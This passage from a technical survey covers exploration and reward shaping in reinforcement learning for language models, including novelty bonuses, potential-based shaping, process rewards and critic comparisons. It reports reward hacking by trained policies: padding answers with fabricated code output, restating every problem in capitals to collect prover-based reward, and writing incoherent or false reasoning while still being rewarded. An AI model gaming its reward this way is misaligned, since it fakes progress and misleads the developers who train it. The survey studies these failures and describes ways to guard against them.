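If the critic predicts −0.8 for a new prompt, the estimated pass rate is 10% and the sampler accepts the prompt 55% of the time. If the policy then fails eight times, the estimate falls to 2.7% and the acceptance probability to 37%. The sampler always accepts a prompt with an estimated pass rate of 50%. Older attempts gradually lose weight, so the acceptance probability of a prompt that was once too hard can rise again.

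The minimum of 0.3 keeps hard prompts in the run. The sampler is at most about three times as likely to pick a middling prompt as a hopeless one, a much weaker bias than dynamic sampling's. However, Shen and colleagues also use dynamic sampling when they train with groups, so the two biases multiply.

The table compares the best checkpoints with and without the sampler.

| Model and rollouts per prompt | Uniform sampling | Difficulty-aware sampling |
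|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters, 8 | 79.04 | 80.49 |
| 35 billion parameters, 1 | 74.40 | 76.94 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 16 | 30.87 | 31.08 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 1 | 30.16 | 30.36 |

The larger model gained 1.5 to 2.5 points. The gain was bigger in single-rollout training, which has no group filter to remove uninformative prompts, though that run also used a minimum of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The differences for the smaller model are too small to mean much, and Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat runs with different seeds. In the runs with groups, the sampler also reduced how many rollouts dynamic sampling discarded.

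The sampler has no effect during the first 40 updates and phases in over the next 80. With eight updates per batch of rollouts, it takes full effect only after 15 batches. It would also change little in a run where nearly every prompt has a pass rate close to zero, because those prompts would all have about the same chance of acceptance. Its main advantage is that a wrong prediction wastes some rollouts but does not cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

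### Measuring novelty without a critic

Other methods reward novelty directly, an approach that Yang and colleagues classify as intrinsic motivation. They can measure novelty by counting how often the policy has produced similar responses before. Counting exact matches is of little use because long responses almost never repeat word for word.

Dai and colleagues tried a count-based exploration bonus before developing CDE. They multiplied each response's embedding, a list of numbers taken from the model's last layer, by a random matrix. They kept only the signs of the results, which assigned the response to one of a fixed number of cells. The bonus depended on how many earlier responses had landed in the same cell. Most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were of little use for identifying new ones.

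*ExTra* (2026) instead uses the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which requires no additional training. A continuous distance keeps small differences that the cells discard. But Dai and colleagues conclude that embeddings barely distinguish one line of reasoning from another. If so, a finer measure of distance may mostly pick up differences in wording.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, estimate counts with random coin flips. Their method, MERCI, works as follows:

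1. Each time a prefix occurs, draw 20 random numbers, each +1 or −1.
2. Train a second copy of the language model, with a small added output network, to predict these numbers from the prefix.
3. Square the predictions and average them. The result is approximately 1/N, where N is the number of times the prefix has occurred.

This works because the coin flips don't depend on the text, so the best prediction for a prefix is the average of all its earlier draws. After one visit, that average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After 100 visits, the positive and negative draws mostly cancel, and the square is about 0.01 on average. Similar prefixes produce similar predictions, so the network can also estimate how familiar a new prefix is.

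MERCI averages these values over selected tokens, takes the square root and compares the results within the group. Only answers with above-average novelty get a bonus, which can change the original advantage by at most 50%. In a group of eight answers with one success, the advantage of a novel but failed answer can rise from −0.38 to −0.19.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) use prediction error instead of counts in *Navigate the Unknown*. They adapt random network distillation, in which one small network learns to reproduce the output of another whose random weights never change. The error is small for familiar inputs and large for unfamiliar ones. An earlier version of the paper called the method i-MENTOR, and the current one calls it IMAGINE.

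Applying this measure to every prefix worked badly. Five responses of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 prefixes, and short prefixes are overrepresented because every response has them. The second network learns short prefixes best, so its error is larger for longer ones and the bonus favours long responses. IMAGINE therefore computes one error for each complete response.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, IMAGINE raised GRPO's accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and from 67.1% to 71.3% on a version of Countdown, averaged over five runs. Responses also became longer, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of more complex reasoning. But the two networks have layers of only 16, 8 and 1 units, and networks this small may respond more to length and wording than to reasoning, which could also explain the longer responses.

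### Paying for irrelevant text

A novelty bonus works best in an environment with a limited number of places to visit, because it fades once the agent has visited them all. A language model, however, can always write something new by adding unrelated code, a rare symbol or a pointless detour that doesn't affect the result. A bonus based on text counts rewards these additions as much as a new method. The perplexity bonus has the same weakness, since a string of random characters has very high perplexity.

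This happened with MERCI. Zhang and colleagues found that the most novel passages included Python code and its supposed output, although the model had no means of running code. They filter the bonus in three stages:

- In mathematics, only the 30% of tokens with the highest novelty in each response count.
- Isolated tokens do not count, only runs of several novel tokens in a row.
- Text that developers consider irrelevant earns nothing. This includes unnecessary code, meaningless repetition and rare characters.

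The table shows how much the filters mattered for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Each figure is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy on single attempts | Solved at least once in 8 to 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| Full MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Without the first two filters | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| Without the filter for irrelevant text | 38.9% | 63.8% |

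Without the last filter, the model performed worse with the bonus than with GRPO alone. This filter is the hardest to transfer to other tasks, because developers must know in advance what counts as irrelevant. A policy could also learn a kind of padding the filter misses. Reading samples of the answers that earn the largest bonuses would help catch this early.

CDE limits the damage by capping the bonus and reducing the perplexity bonus later in training. IMAGINE does so by giving its bonus only to wrong answers, so the total bonus shrinks as the model improves. When rewards are sparse, though, nearly every answer is wrong and gets the bonus.

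### Counting final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, avoid much of this problem by counting only final answers. Even with many samples, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics problem on average. Adding irrelevant text does not make a final answer new, and a program can check whether two answers are mathematically equivalent.

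The basic bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the policy has given the same answer to the same question. Song and colleagues update only the reasoning tokens, not those of the final answer, so that the policy doesn't learn to earn the bonus by writing a random number after its usual reasoning.

This basic version solved more training problems than GRPO but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that it encourages the policy to repeat wrong answers. Retrying an option in a game with random payoffs provides new information, but a wrong final answer will always be wrong, and it still earns a bonus of 0.5 on its fourth appearance.

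They therefore subtract a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus. An answer then gets a positive bonus the first three times it appears, none the fourth time and a negative one from the fifth on. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. Six are the same answer, which the policy has now given 100 times, one is an answer it has given once before, and one is new. Before scaling, the bonuses are −0.4 for each of the six, +0.21 for the second appearance and +0.5 for the new answer. The update moves the policy away from its usual mistake and towards reasoning that leads to other answers. The bonus is switched off when all answers in a group are correct, so that it does not penalise the policy for repeating a correct answer.

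Another version penalises answers that repeat within the current batch, without counting answers from earlier batches. It is meant to keep the finished model's answers varied, whereas the historical count is meant to make the model try more answers during training.

Over three random seeds, both versions beat GRPO on nearly all measures, from the success rate on a single attempt to the chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts. The exception came early in training, when exploration lowered accuracy, as it had with CDE. After 100 steps, a Qwen model trained with the historical bonus had a lower single-attempt score than one trained with GRPO, but a much higher chance of success in 32 attempts.

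The same experiments provide direct evidence that certainty spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. Song and colleagues counted the different answers the policy gave to questions it had never solved, and found fewer during ordinary reinforcement learning than when they drew the same number of samples from the original model. Groups of samples with no correct answer contribute no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have come largely from training on other questions.

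The method is limited to tasks with short answers that a program can compare. Proofs and computer programs rarely have a single final answer to count, and yes-or-no questions have too few possible answers for counting to help.

### What remains when every answer fails

The bonuses behave very differently in an all-wrong group, which is where a sparse run most needs them.

| Method | Effect on an all-wrong group |
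|---|---|
| CDE, perplexity bonus, failures score 0 | None |
| CDE, perplexity bonus, failures score −1 | Surprising failures become more likely, confident ones less likely |
| CDE, disagreement between heads | Slightly smaller penalties where the heads disagree |
| MERCI | None, because the bonus is capped at half of an advantage that is already zero |
| IMAGINE | All answers become more likely, unfamiliar ones most |
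| Outcome counts with a constant subtracted | Rare answers become more likely, repeated ones less likely |

IMAGINE has an effect in these groups because it adds its bonus after GRPO has computed the advantages. But the bonus is never negative, so it reinforces every sampled failure to some degree, the opposite of what AVSPO's virtual rewards do. The bonus may also not fade in a long run without successes, because IMAGINE divides the prediction error by its recent spread, which keeps the bonus at a similar size even as all the errors shrink.

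For tasks with short answers, outcome counts are the most promising choice when rewards are sparse, because they use failed attempts to rule out answers. But none of these experiments tested pass rates near 1% separately, so this preference is based mainly on how the methods work.

In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out that exploration bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. They instead change the objective to succeeding at least once in K attempts. An answer's advantage is the chance that a set of K answers containing it includes a success, minus the same chance for sets without it. In a group of eight answers with K = 4, a lone success gets +1 and each failure gets −1/7. If five of the eight are correct, every set of four contains a success, so all the advantages are zero and the group doesn't push the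 policy toward a single solution. This preserves variety on problems the policy can already solve, but a group with no correct answers still contributes nothing.

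## Shaping the reward to mark progress

When every answer in a group fails, some may still have come closer to a solution than others. Reward shaping turns those differences into a training signal by adding scores for the steps of a response to the reward for its final answer. A program or a second model assigns these scores. Unlike novelty bonuses, which favour whatever is unfamiliar, they favour steps that seem to lead towards success.

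The policy may learn to collect the added rewards without solving the task. The oldest result in this area describes a kind of added reward that avoids this problem, but that kind has no effect on GRPO.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a number that rates how promising each state is. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the response so far. Each step earns an extra reward of

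F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

where γ is the discount. They proved that this addition never changes which policy is best, even if the potential is badly wrong. Any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal, unless developers know more about the task.

If an agent gets a fixed bonus of 0.01 for every valid action and 1 for finishing, 200 aimless actions earn twice as much as finishing at once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour long or unfinished attempts in this way. A bonus given once per milestone cannot be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which attempts score best. With potential-based shaping, an agent that moves forward and then back loses the reward it gained.

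*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that, in tasks that end, the guarantee holds only if the potential of every final state is zero. This matters for language models because otherwise each response keeps the potential of its last state as a permanent bonus.

Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. The same paper cites a proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed, pretrained potential because the standard guarantee does not directly cover one trained alongside the policy. The software can freeze the potential before sampling each batch and use that version to score every step in the batch. The additions then cancel within each response, and the potential can still change between batches.

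### Why whole-response comparisons cancel the additions

Let s₀ be the prompt and s₁, s₂ and so on the states after each step. With γ at 1 and a final potential of zero, the additions over a response of T steps sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = −Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the prompt remains. This is the same for every response in a group, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and it doesn't affect the standard deviation. GRPO therefore computes the same advantages with or without the shaping, and a group in which every response fails still gets no signal.

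The added rewards matter only if training credits steps separately. From state s onwards, the remaining additions sum to −Φ(s), so the reward still to come is R − Φ(s), where R is the reward for the final answer. This is PPO's advantage at λ = 1, with the potential Φ(s) in place of the critic's prediction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) states the general result that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same.

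The table works this out for a group of one correct and one wrong response, each with three steps. The potentials are invented.

| Response and step | Potential before | Potential after | Reward for this step | Reward still to come | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Correct, 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Correct, 3 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1 |
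| Wrong, 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Wrong, 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

The shaped rewards total 0.8 for the correct response and −0.2 for the wrong one. They differ by 1, as they did before shaping, so GRPO's advantages are still +1 and −1.

The two middle columns affect exploration differently. Crediting each step with the reward still to come makes the potential a baseline, which can reduce noise but cannot change the average update. If the policy never solves a prompt, that average is still zero. Crediting each step only with its own reward, as GAE does at λ = 0, can change the policy even when no response succeeds. The promising first step of the wrong response then gets +0.3. But the guarantee no longer applies, because the update follows the potential even where it is wrong.

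Older studies found large gains from shaping partly because they used a different kind of learner. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting a learner's Q-values, its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, at the potential. If a learner chooses actions by comparing Q-values, changing their starting values changes what it tries. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that the benefit depends on these starting values. A language model samples from its own probabilities instead, so a potential used as a baseline doesn't affect what it tries first.

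To use shaping with a critic-free learner that compares whole responses, developers must therefore either credit steps separately or add a reward that does not cancel out. The second option may change the best policy and give the model something to exploit.

### Crediting steps without a critic

Agents sometimes return to the same situation, which makes step-by-step comparison possible without a critic. GiGPO, as *TAPO* (2026) describes it, compares all the steps in a group that start from the same observation. It multiplies the resulting step-level advantage by a weight and adds it to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

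A potential that depends only on the observation also cancels here if the comparison uses the reward still to come, because all the compared steps start with the same Φ. GiGPO also gains nothing from a success-only reward when every attempt fails. It assigns credit more precisely in groups that contain both successes and failures, mainly in tasks where situations recur. Situations rarely recur in written solutions, because the text usually differs after any shared opening.

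Crediting each step with only its own reward is riskier, and it helps explain the collapse of Wang's household agents. Their prediction bonus was a change in potential, so its sum over an attempt was small. But the training code treated every step as a separate sample and divided by the spread of up to 200 step rewards in a group. In groups where every attempt failed, this turned tiny changes in potential into advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction, even though the total bonus was bounded.

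### Progress as judged by a second policy

When the policy always fails, even a perfect critic can only predict failure, so a useful potential must include information from a source other than the policy's own successes.

Early process reward models, which score steps instead of finished answers, relied on people to label each step. Later models replaced most of this labour with sampled continuations, as Yang and colleagues recount. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, note that automated versions had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2% over outcome rewards. They proposed instead scoring each step by how much it raises the chance that another policy, the prover, will finish correctly.

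The reward they use for a step is

Q(step) + α · [prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it]

where Q is the chance that the policy being trained succeeds after taking the step. A process advantage verifier, or PAV, predicts the prover's part.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Setlur and colleagues show that using the policy as its own prover gives the same average update as outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover is no better, because it can recover from nearly any step and so rates them all about the same. A very weak prover also rates them about the same, because it fails whichever step it starts from.

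One way to get a suitable prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. If a good step raises the policy's chance from 1% to 3%, a best-of-4 prover's chance rises from 3.9% to 11.5%, so the step earns 0.075 instead of 0.02. With K = 32, it earns 0.35. When the policy is already good, large values of K shrink these differences instead.

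The changes in the prover's chance of success also come from a potential, so over a whole response they sum to the final reward minus the prover's chance of success at the prompt. A group comparison would cancel them, and crediting each step with all later progress would turn them into a baseline. PAVs can do more because they credit each step only with its own progress, so the policy learns to make steps that would help the prover, even in responses that end in failure. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles imitating the prover, which is why they keep the policy's own chance of success in the formula.

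The first test used an artificial task with a very rare reward. The model had to produce a hidden five-token sequence within ten tokens, using a vocabulary of 15. With exact progress rewards, it reached 100% success within 350 updates, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Progress rewards helped only when the prover had middling skill.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. PAVs raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards, and matched them with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, although each policy soon surpassed it. The initial model failed to solve some problems in 256 attempts, and the PAV-trained policy solved substantially more of these than the outcome-trained one. This result is the most relevant to exploration because the starting policy almost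 never solved these problems.

The runs used a learned value function as a baseline, so they don't show how PAVs would perform without a critic. The sample savings also leave out the data needed to train the verifier. For each initial model, that data contained over 300,000 prefixes with about 20 continuations each, or some six million continuations. The smaller model's whole reinforcement learning run used about 320,000 responses, so a verifier has to be reused across several runs before it saves computation overall.

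### How a model learned to rephrase

Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and restate the question in capital letters.

A step that only restates the question earns a high score because a capable prover can still solve the problem from there, even though the step makes no progress. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, the model wrote the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. It never stopped restating questions, although correct answers would have earned a higher reward, and repeated runs showed similar behaviour.

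In theory, rewarding the chance of success and rewarding the change in it should produce the same update, because the two differ only by the score of the starting state. This holds if training compares every possible step from that state. In practice, the software samples one step and reinforces it if the score is high, even if the score was already high before the step. Subtracting the earlier score removes this unearned reward. The failure thus came from noise and poor credit assignment, and a reward that appears safe in theory can still cause it.

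### Implicit process rewards

PRIME, a method from 2025, gets token-level scores without labelling steps or sampling continuations. Developers train a second language model on responses whose final answers a checker has marked right or wrong. The reward for a token is

rₜ = β · log(probability under the second model / probability under a reference model)

Training adjusts the second model so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether the answer is correct. With β at 0.05, a token earns about 0.035 if the second model assigns it twice the probability that the reference does. The second model keeps learning from new rollouts during the run.

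The sum differs between responses, so it does not cancel within a group. It adds the second model's score for each answer to the checker's result. This provides a signal in groups in which every answer is wrong, but the second model, like a critic, needs successes in its training data.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a PRIME-style reward as a control. They compared the direction of its update with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, using only the part of the update that reweighting whole responses could not reproduce. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the PRIME-style reward scored −0.01, no better than randomly shuffled step rewards. But this control took its probabilities from the policy itself rather than from a model trained to recognise correct answers, so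 the result is only weak evidence about PRIME as designed.

### Step rewards from the policy's own continuations

The main subject of that study was a reward much like VinePPO's, using four continuations from each of five points in a response. This reward scored 0.84 on the same test of direction.

After the same number of training updates, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters was only 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this method than with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Sampling one continuation from each point in a response, instead of four, reduced these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

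This fits the argument for a separate prover. Success rates estimated from the policy's own continuations can reduce noise, but they don't change the average direction of the update, so a small gain per update is unsurprising. The study does not test PAVs, which use another policy and need no new continuations during the run. It also does not focus on extremely sparse tasks, where GRPO's extra updates might contain almost no successes. VinePPO's failure on the ten-branch graphs suggests that continuations from the policy wouldn't help on those tasks either.

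In a separate experiment, a good step reward lowered accuracy when it got too much weight. Singh and colleagues added the reward to GRPO's advantage with weights between 0.25 and 5. Weights of up to 1 made no meaningful difference after equal numbers of updates. With a weight of 5, final accuracy was 12.4 points lower than with GRPO. In the checkpoints they examined, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the reward still pointed in almost exactly the right direction. Entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as with low weights. Testing the reward's direction before the run would not have revealed this problem.

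### Partial credit for unfinished tasks

For long agent tasks, a program can sometimes check how much of the work is complete. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, built 1,170 computer tasks that allow this, such as repairing a damaged sales database. They first generated the correct data and every correct intermediate state, then corrupted the files that the agent receives. A program can then score progress against these correct states without a learned model.

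The progress score Φ runs from 0 to 1. It is a weighted sum of checks, and a check counts only as far as the steps it depends on are complete. The reward for an attempt is

R = (1 if the agent submits a correct result, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

Potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero, but Hu and colleagues deliberately keep it, so the added rewards no longer cancel out. In one group of eight attempts, two agents submitted incomplete databases, five ran out of space for text, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. A success-only reward gives all eight zero, while the progress score ranks them.

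A correct submission earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25, so no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. But a strategy that never succeeds can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. Suppose a cautious strategy always reaches a progress score of 0.9 but never finishes, for a reward of 0.225. A bolder strategy that sometimes finishes and otherwise makes no progress earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 18% of the time. Hu and colleagues recognise that such reversals are possible. These reversals matter most in sparse runs, where success rates are far below 18%.

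In all-failed groups, GRPO also cancels the factor of 0.25 when it divides by the standard deviation, as it did with Wang's prediction bonus. The amplified score is useful only as long as it reflects real progress.

Hu and colleagues therefore test each task's progress score before they admit the task. Fourteen attempts to earn credit without doing the work must all score zero, and the score must rise over the course of a known solution. The agent never sees the grading code. The progress scorer shares no code with the final checker or the reference solutions, so a bug in one is less likely to affect the others.

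After training on these tasks, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 28% of the problems in the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam in at least one of five attempts. That share was 65% higher than before training and matched those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The gain reflects both the new tasks and the new reward, so it does not measure the effect of shaping alone. It shows that a model can learn a great deal under a reward that gives credit for partial progress, without that credit disrupting its training.

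Few tasks come with a complete record of correct intermediate states. A common substitute in programming is the share of tests passed, but a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no question. Rubric scores also give partial credit, but they depend on the grading model's judgement.

### Format rewards and shallow reasoning

A simpler addition is a reward for following a format, such as putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. When successes are rare, the influence of this reward depends heavily on whether the group of responses contains one.

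Suppose correct format earns 0.1 and all eight answers in a group are wrong, four of them well formatted. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the four had solved the problem. If one of the formatted answers is correct, it gets +2.62, while the other formatted answers get −0.21 and the unformatted ones −0.50. Format therefore dominates the early updates, when no answers are correct. The risk is limited because this signal disappears once every answer has the right format. The format reward helps if bad formatting was hiding correct answers. Otherwise, it only delays the problem of finding them.

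Some runs don't need a separate format reward because the checker already enforces the format. Singh and colleagues found that when their checker also accepted answers outside the required box, models gradually stopped using the box. A strict checker prevented this without lowering accuracy. Early in a run with sparse rewards, though, a strict checker can reduce a low pass rate to zero, so a small format reward may work better until the policy has learned the format.

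Correct formatting does not guarantee useful reasoning. In the RAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues rewarded agents for completing tasks and subtracted 0.1 for responses without the required reasoning section. The agents kept the section but wrote less in it over time. On the Sokoban puzzle, its average length fell from 307 tokens to 105 after 100 steps and 90 after 200. Some agents still earned high rewards while writing incoherent reasoning or describing things that weren't there.

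Shorter reasoning did not always hurt performance. Agents trained without a reasoning section solved about as many Sokoban puzzles as agents trained with one (20.7% against 21.5%), and more puzzles in a version with unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). On the single-turn Bandit task, agents that reasoned did better, succeeding 100% of the time on new options, compared with 81% for agents that did not.

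Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only success does not keep an agent's written reasoning accurate. They suspect this is because such rewards score sound reasoning and lucky trial and error the same. They suggest rewarding partial correctness but did not test it. It is still unknown whether finer rewards would keep the reasoning accurate, since a model could learn to write whatever reasoning scores well.

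### Shaping that makes a critic useful sooner

Shaping can also help a run that has a critic by producing the successes the critic needs to learn from. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) tested this with small PPO agents in simple grid worlds. A language model advised the agents, which were not language models themselves.

Before training, the language model suggests subgoals and short sequences of actions, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. A memory stores these suggestions together with the agent's own best attempts. Each action then gets a utility score U according to how closely it matches a stored sequence for the current subgoal. An action that matches nothing gets zero. The agent learns from

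new advantage = η · A + ξ · U

where A is the ordinary advantage based on the critic. The weight ξ fades to zero during training, and η rises to 1.

This addition has no potential-based guarantee, so its safety depends on fading it out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that also shrinks arbitrary shaping rewards until the original task's reward determines which policy is best. Fading restores the right objective, but it cannot bring back variety the policy has already lost.

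To find out when the critic began to matter, Nourzad and Joe-Wong ran agents with different values of η, the weight on the critic's advantages. Changing η made no difference while those advantages carried little information. Results began to differ at iteration 131 without shaping and between iterations 81 and 113 with it, depending on ξ. The best shaped setting achieved about 2.5 times the return of the unshaped runs.

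This measure is indirect because it tracks the agents' returns, not the accuracy of the critic's predictions. The likely explanation is that guided agents reached the goal sooner, which gave the critic successes to learn from. That mechanism should also apply to language models, but the timing will not carry over.

On a task with lava, where mistakes are irreversible, ordinary PPO almost never succeeded, while the shaped agent learned steadily. On Frozen Lake, PPO eventually caught up. Another method, which used a language model's plans for potential-based shaping, learned faster than MIRA at first but levelled off lower. The quality of the advice also mattered. One language model's advice was to check the door after every pickup, and the agents that learned from it wasted steps.

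### A procedure for adding progress rewards

No study has tested the following steps together, but each follows from the results above.

1. **Decide what the addition is for.** If the run already has successes and the problem is noise, use a potential as a baseline for each step. This amounts to using a critic, so the tests for critics apply. If nearly every group fails, the run needs a reward that does not cancel, such as partial credit or progress under another policy. That reward will change the objective.

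2. **Choose a signal that is hard to earn without progress.** Score the pilot's rollouts before training. In groups that contain successes, the successful responses should usually score higher before their final answers appear. Then try to cheat the scorer with empty files, restated questions and repeated steps. Reward changes in the score, so that an idle step earns nothing.

3. **Cap the addition according to the pass rate.** Failure should always earn less than success, but a sparse run needs a stricter limit. Suppose a bold strategy succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while a cautious one always reaches a progress score of 0.9. The bold strategy earns more on average only if the weight on progress is below about 0.06. Such a cap works only without division by the group's standard deviation, which would cancel it in every all-failed group.

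4. **Reduce the weight as real successes appear.** The share of groups with at least one success is a better guide than a fixed number of steps. Like the cap, a gradual reduction works only without the division by the standard deviation. Leave enough of the run for training on the original reward alone.

5. **Track true success separately.** Measure the pass rate on held-out prompts with the original checker and no additions, and compare it with the average progress score of failed attempts. If the progress score keeps rising while the pass rate stays flat, read the highest-scoring failures. They may be close to a solution, in which case the run needs more time, or they may show the model's equivalent of rephrasing the problem, in which case the reward needs to change before training continues.

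## Comparing critic-based and critic-free runs fairly

A run without a critic can fail early because it lacks a critic, but also because the prompts are too hard, the learning rate is too high or the rollouts are out of date. To find out whether a critic would have prevented the failure, researchers need to compare runs that differ only in whether they use a critic.

### What a fair comparison needs

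Both runs should start from the same model, train on the same prompts, and use the same number of rollouts, including those the software discards and those used to pretrain the critic. Matching the number of updates is not enough. For example, Singh and colleagues' step-reward method outperformed GRPO after equal updates but did worse than GRPO when both methods generated the same amount of text.

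The policy loss has to match too, because changing it can affect accuracy more than adding a critic does. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, stricter clipping raised GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84.2% to 93.5%. SAO, which combines the same clipping with a critic, reached 97.3%. SAO's lead is 13.1 points over ordinary GRPO but only 3.8 over GRPO with the same clipping, so comparing SAO with ordinary GRPO would overstate the critic's effect.

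Both methods also need a similar amount of tuning, since a learning rate that works well for one can make the other train poorly. Repeating the runs with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between methods is due to chance. Researchers need training curves for the first few hundred updates, because a final score does not show when two runs began to differ.

Even a comparison that meets all these conditions shows only that a critic helped. To show that its absence caused an early failure, researchers would also have to add a critic to the failing run and see whether the run recovers.

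### The scores

The table lists the main head-to-head results. Pan and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO on Sokoban, Frozen Lake, competition mathematics and WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. Hou and colleagues tested SAO on AIME 2025 and on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Shen and colleagues compared S3AC with an updated version of GRPO and with REINFORCE++, which samples one answer per prompt and takes its baseline from the whole batch.

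| Test | Before training | With a critic | Without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVPO paper, Sokoban | 13.9% | 31.4% (PPO) | 15.6% (GRPO) |
| EVPO paper, Frozen Lake | 13.3% | 61.1% (PPO) | 23.4% (GRPO) |
| EVPO paper, WebShop | 2.5% | 25.2% (PPO) | 14.3% (GRPO) |
| EVPO paper, mathematics | 33.2% | 37.3% (PPO) | 37.9% (GRPO) |
| SAO, AIME 2025 | 80.4% | 97.3% | 93.5% (GRPO, same clipping) |
| SAO, SWE-Bench Verified | 23.0% | 29.8% | 27.0% (GRPO, same clipping) |
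| S3AC, 35 billion parameters, groups | not reported | 80.5 | 76.4 (updated GRPO) |
| S3AC, 397 billion parameters, groups | not reported | 87.3 | 85.1 (updated GRPO) |
| S3AC, 35 billion parameters, one answer per prompt | not reported | 80.9 | 70.4 (REINFORCE++) |

Qi and colleagues published curves instead of a table of scores. BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about equally well with the base version of the larger model. AsyPPO, which uses two small critics, also outperformed GRPO. But the gains that Liu and colleagues highlight for AsyPPO, from about 3 to just over 6 points, are over PPO with a full-sized critic. Those gains show that small critics can replace a full-sized one, not that using a critic is better than using none.

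Some of the differences in the table are small. Pan and colleagues tested each method on 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so GRPO's lead in mathematics is three correct answers out of 512. With only 32 problems, the standard error of a score can reach nine percentage points. SAO's lead on AIME 2025 is about one problem out of 30, and its lead on SWE-Bench Verified is 14 out of 500. The 38-point gap on Frozen Lake is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, though it could still depend on the training run.

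### How fair the comparisons are

The next table judges the main comparisons by the conditions above. In each one, both methods started from the same model.

| Comparison | Same number of rollouts | Same policy loss | Similar tuning | Repeated training runs | Early curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVPO paper, PPO and GRPO | Yes, except on Sokoban (500 steps for PPO, 400 for GRPO) | Nearly; GRPO also divides by the standard deviation | No, learning rates chosen using PPO | None reported | Yes |
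| RAGEN, PPO and GRPO | Yes | Yes | Not stated | None reported | Yes |
| SAO and GRPO | Yes, apart from pretraining the critic | Yes | Not stated | None reported | Yes |
| S3AC and GRPO, groups | Per update, apart from discarded groups and pretraining | Nearly; only GRPO had an entropy control | Not stated | Not systematic | Yes |
| S3AC and REINFORCE++ | Per update, apart from pretraining | Yes | Not stated | Not systematic | Yes |
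| BPCO and Dr. GRPO | Yes | Yes | Not stated | None reported | Yes |

BPCO's comparison comes closest to a fair test. It also included an older critic recipe, with unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, that recipe stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. If Qi and colleagues had tested only that recipe, the critic would have looked like the cause of an early failure.

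SAO and BPCO also sample one answer per prompt, whereas the group methods sample 8 or 16. With the same number of rollouts per update, the critic-based runs therefore cover 8 or 16 times as many prompts. Some of their lead may come from this variety, which is hard to separate from the effect of the critic.

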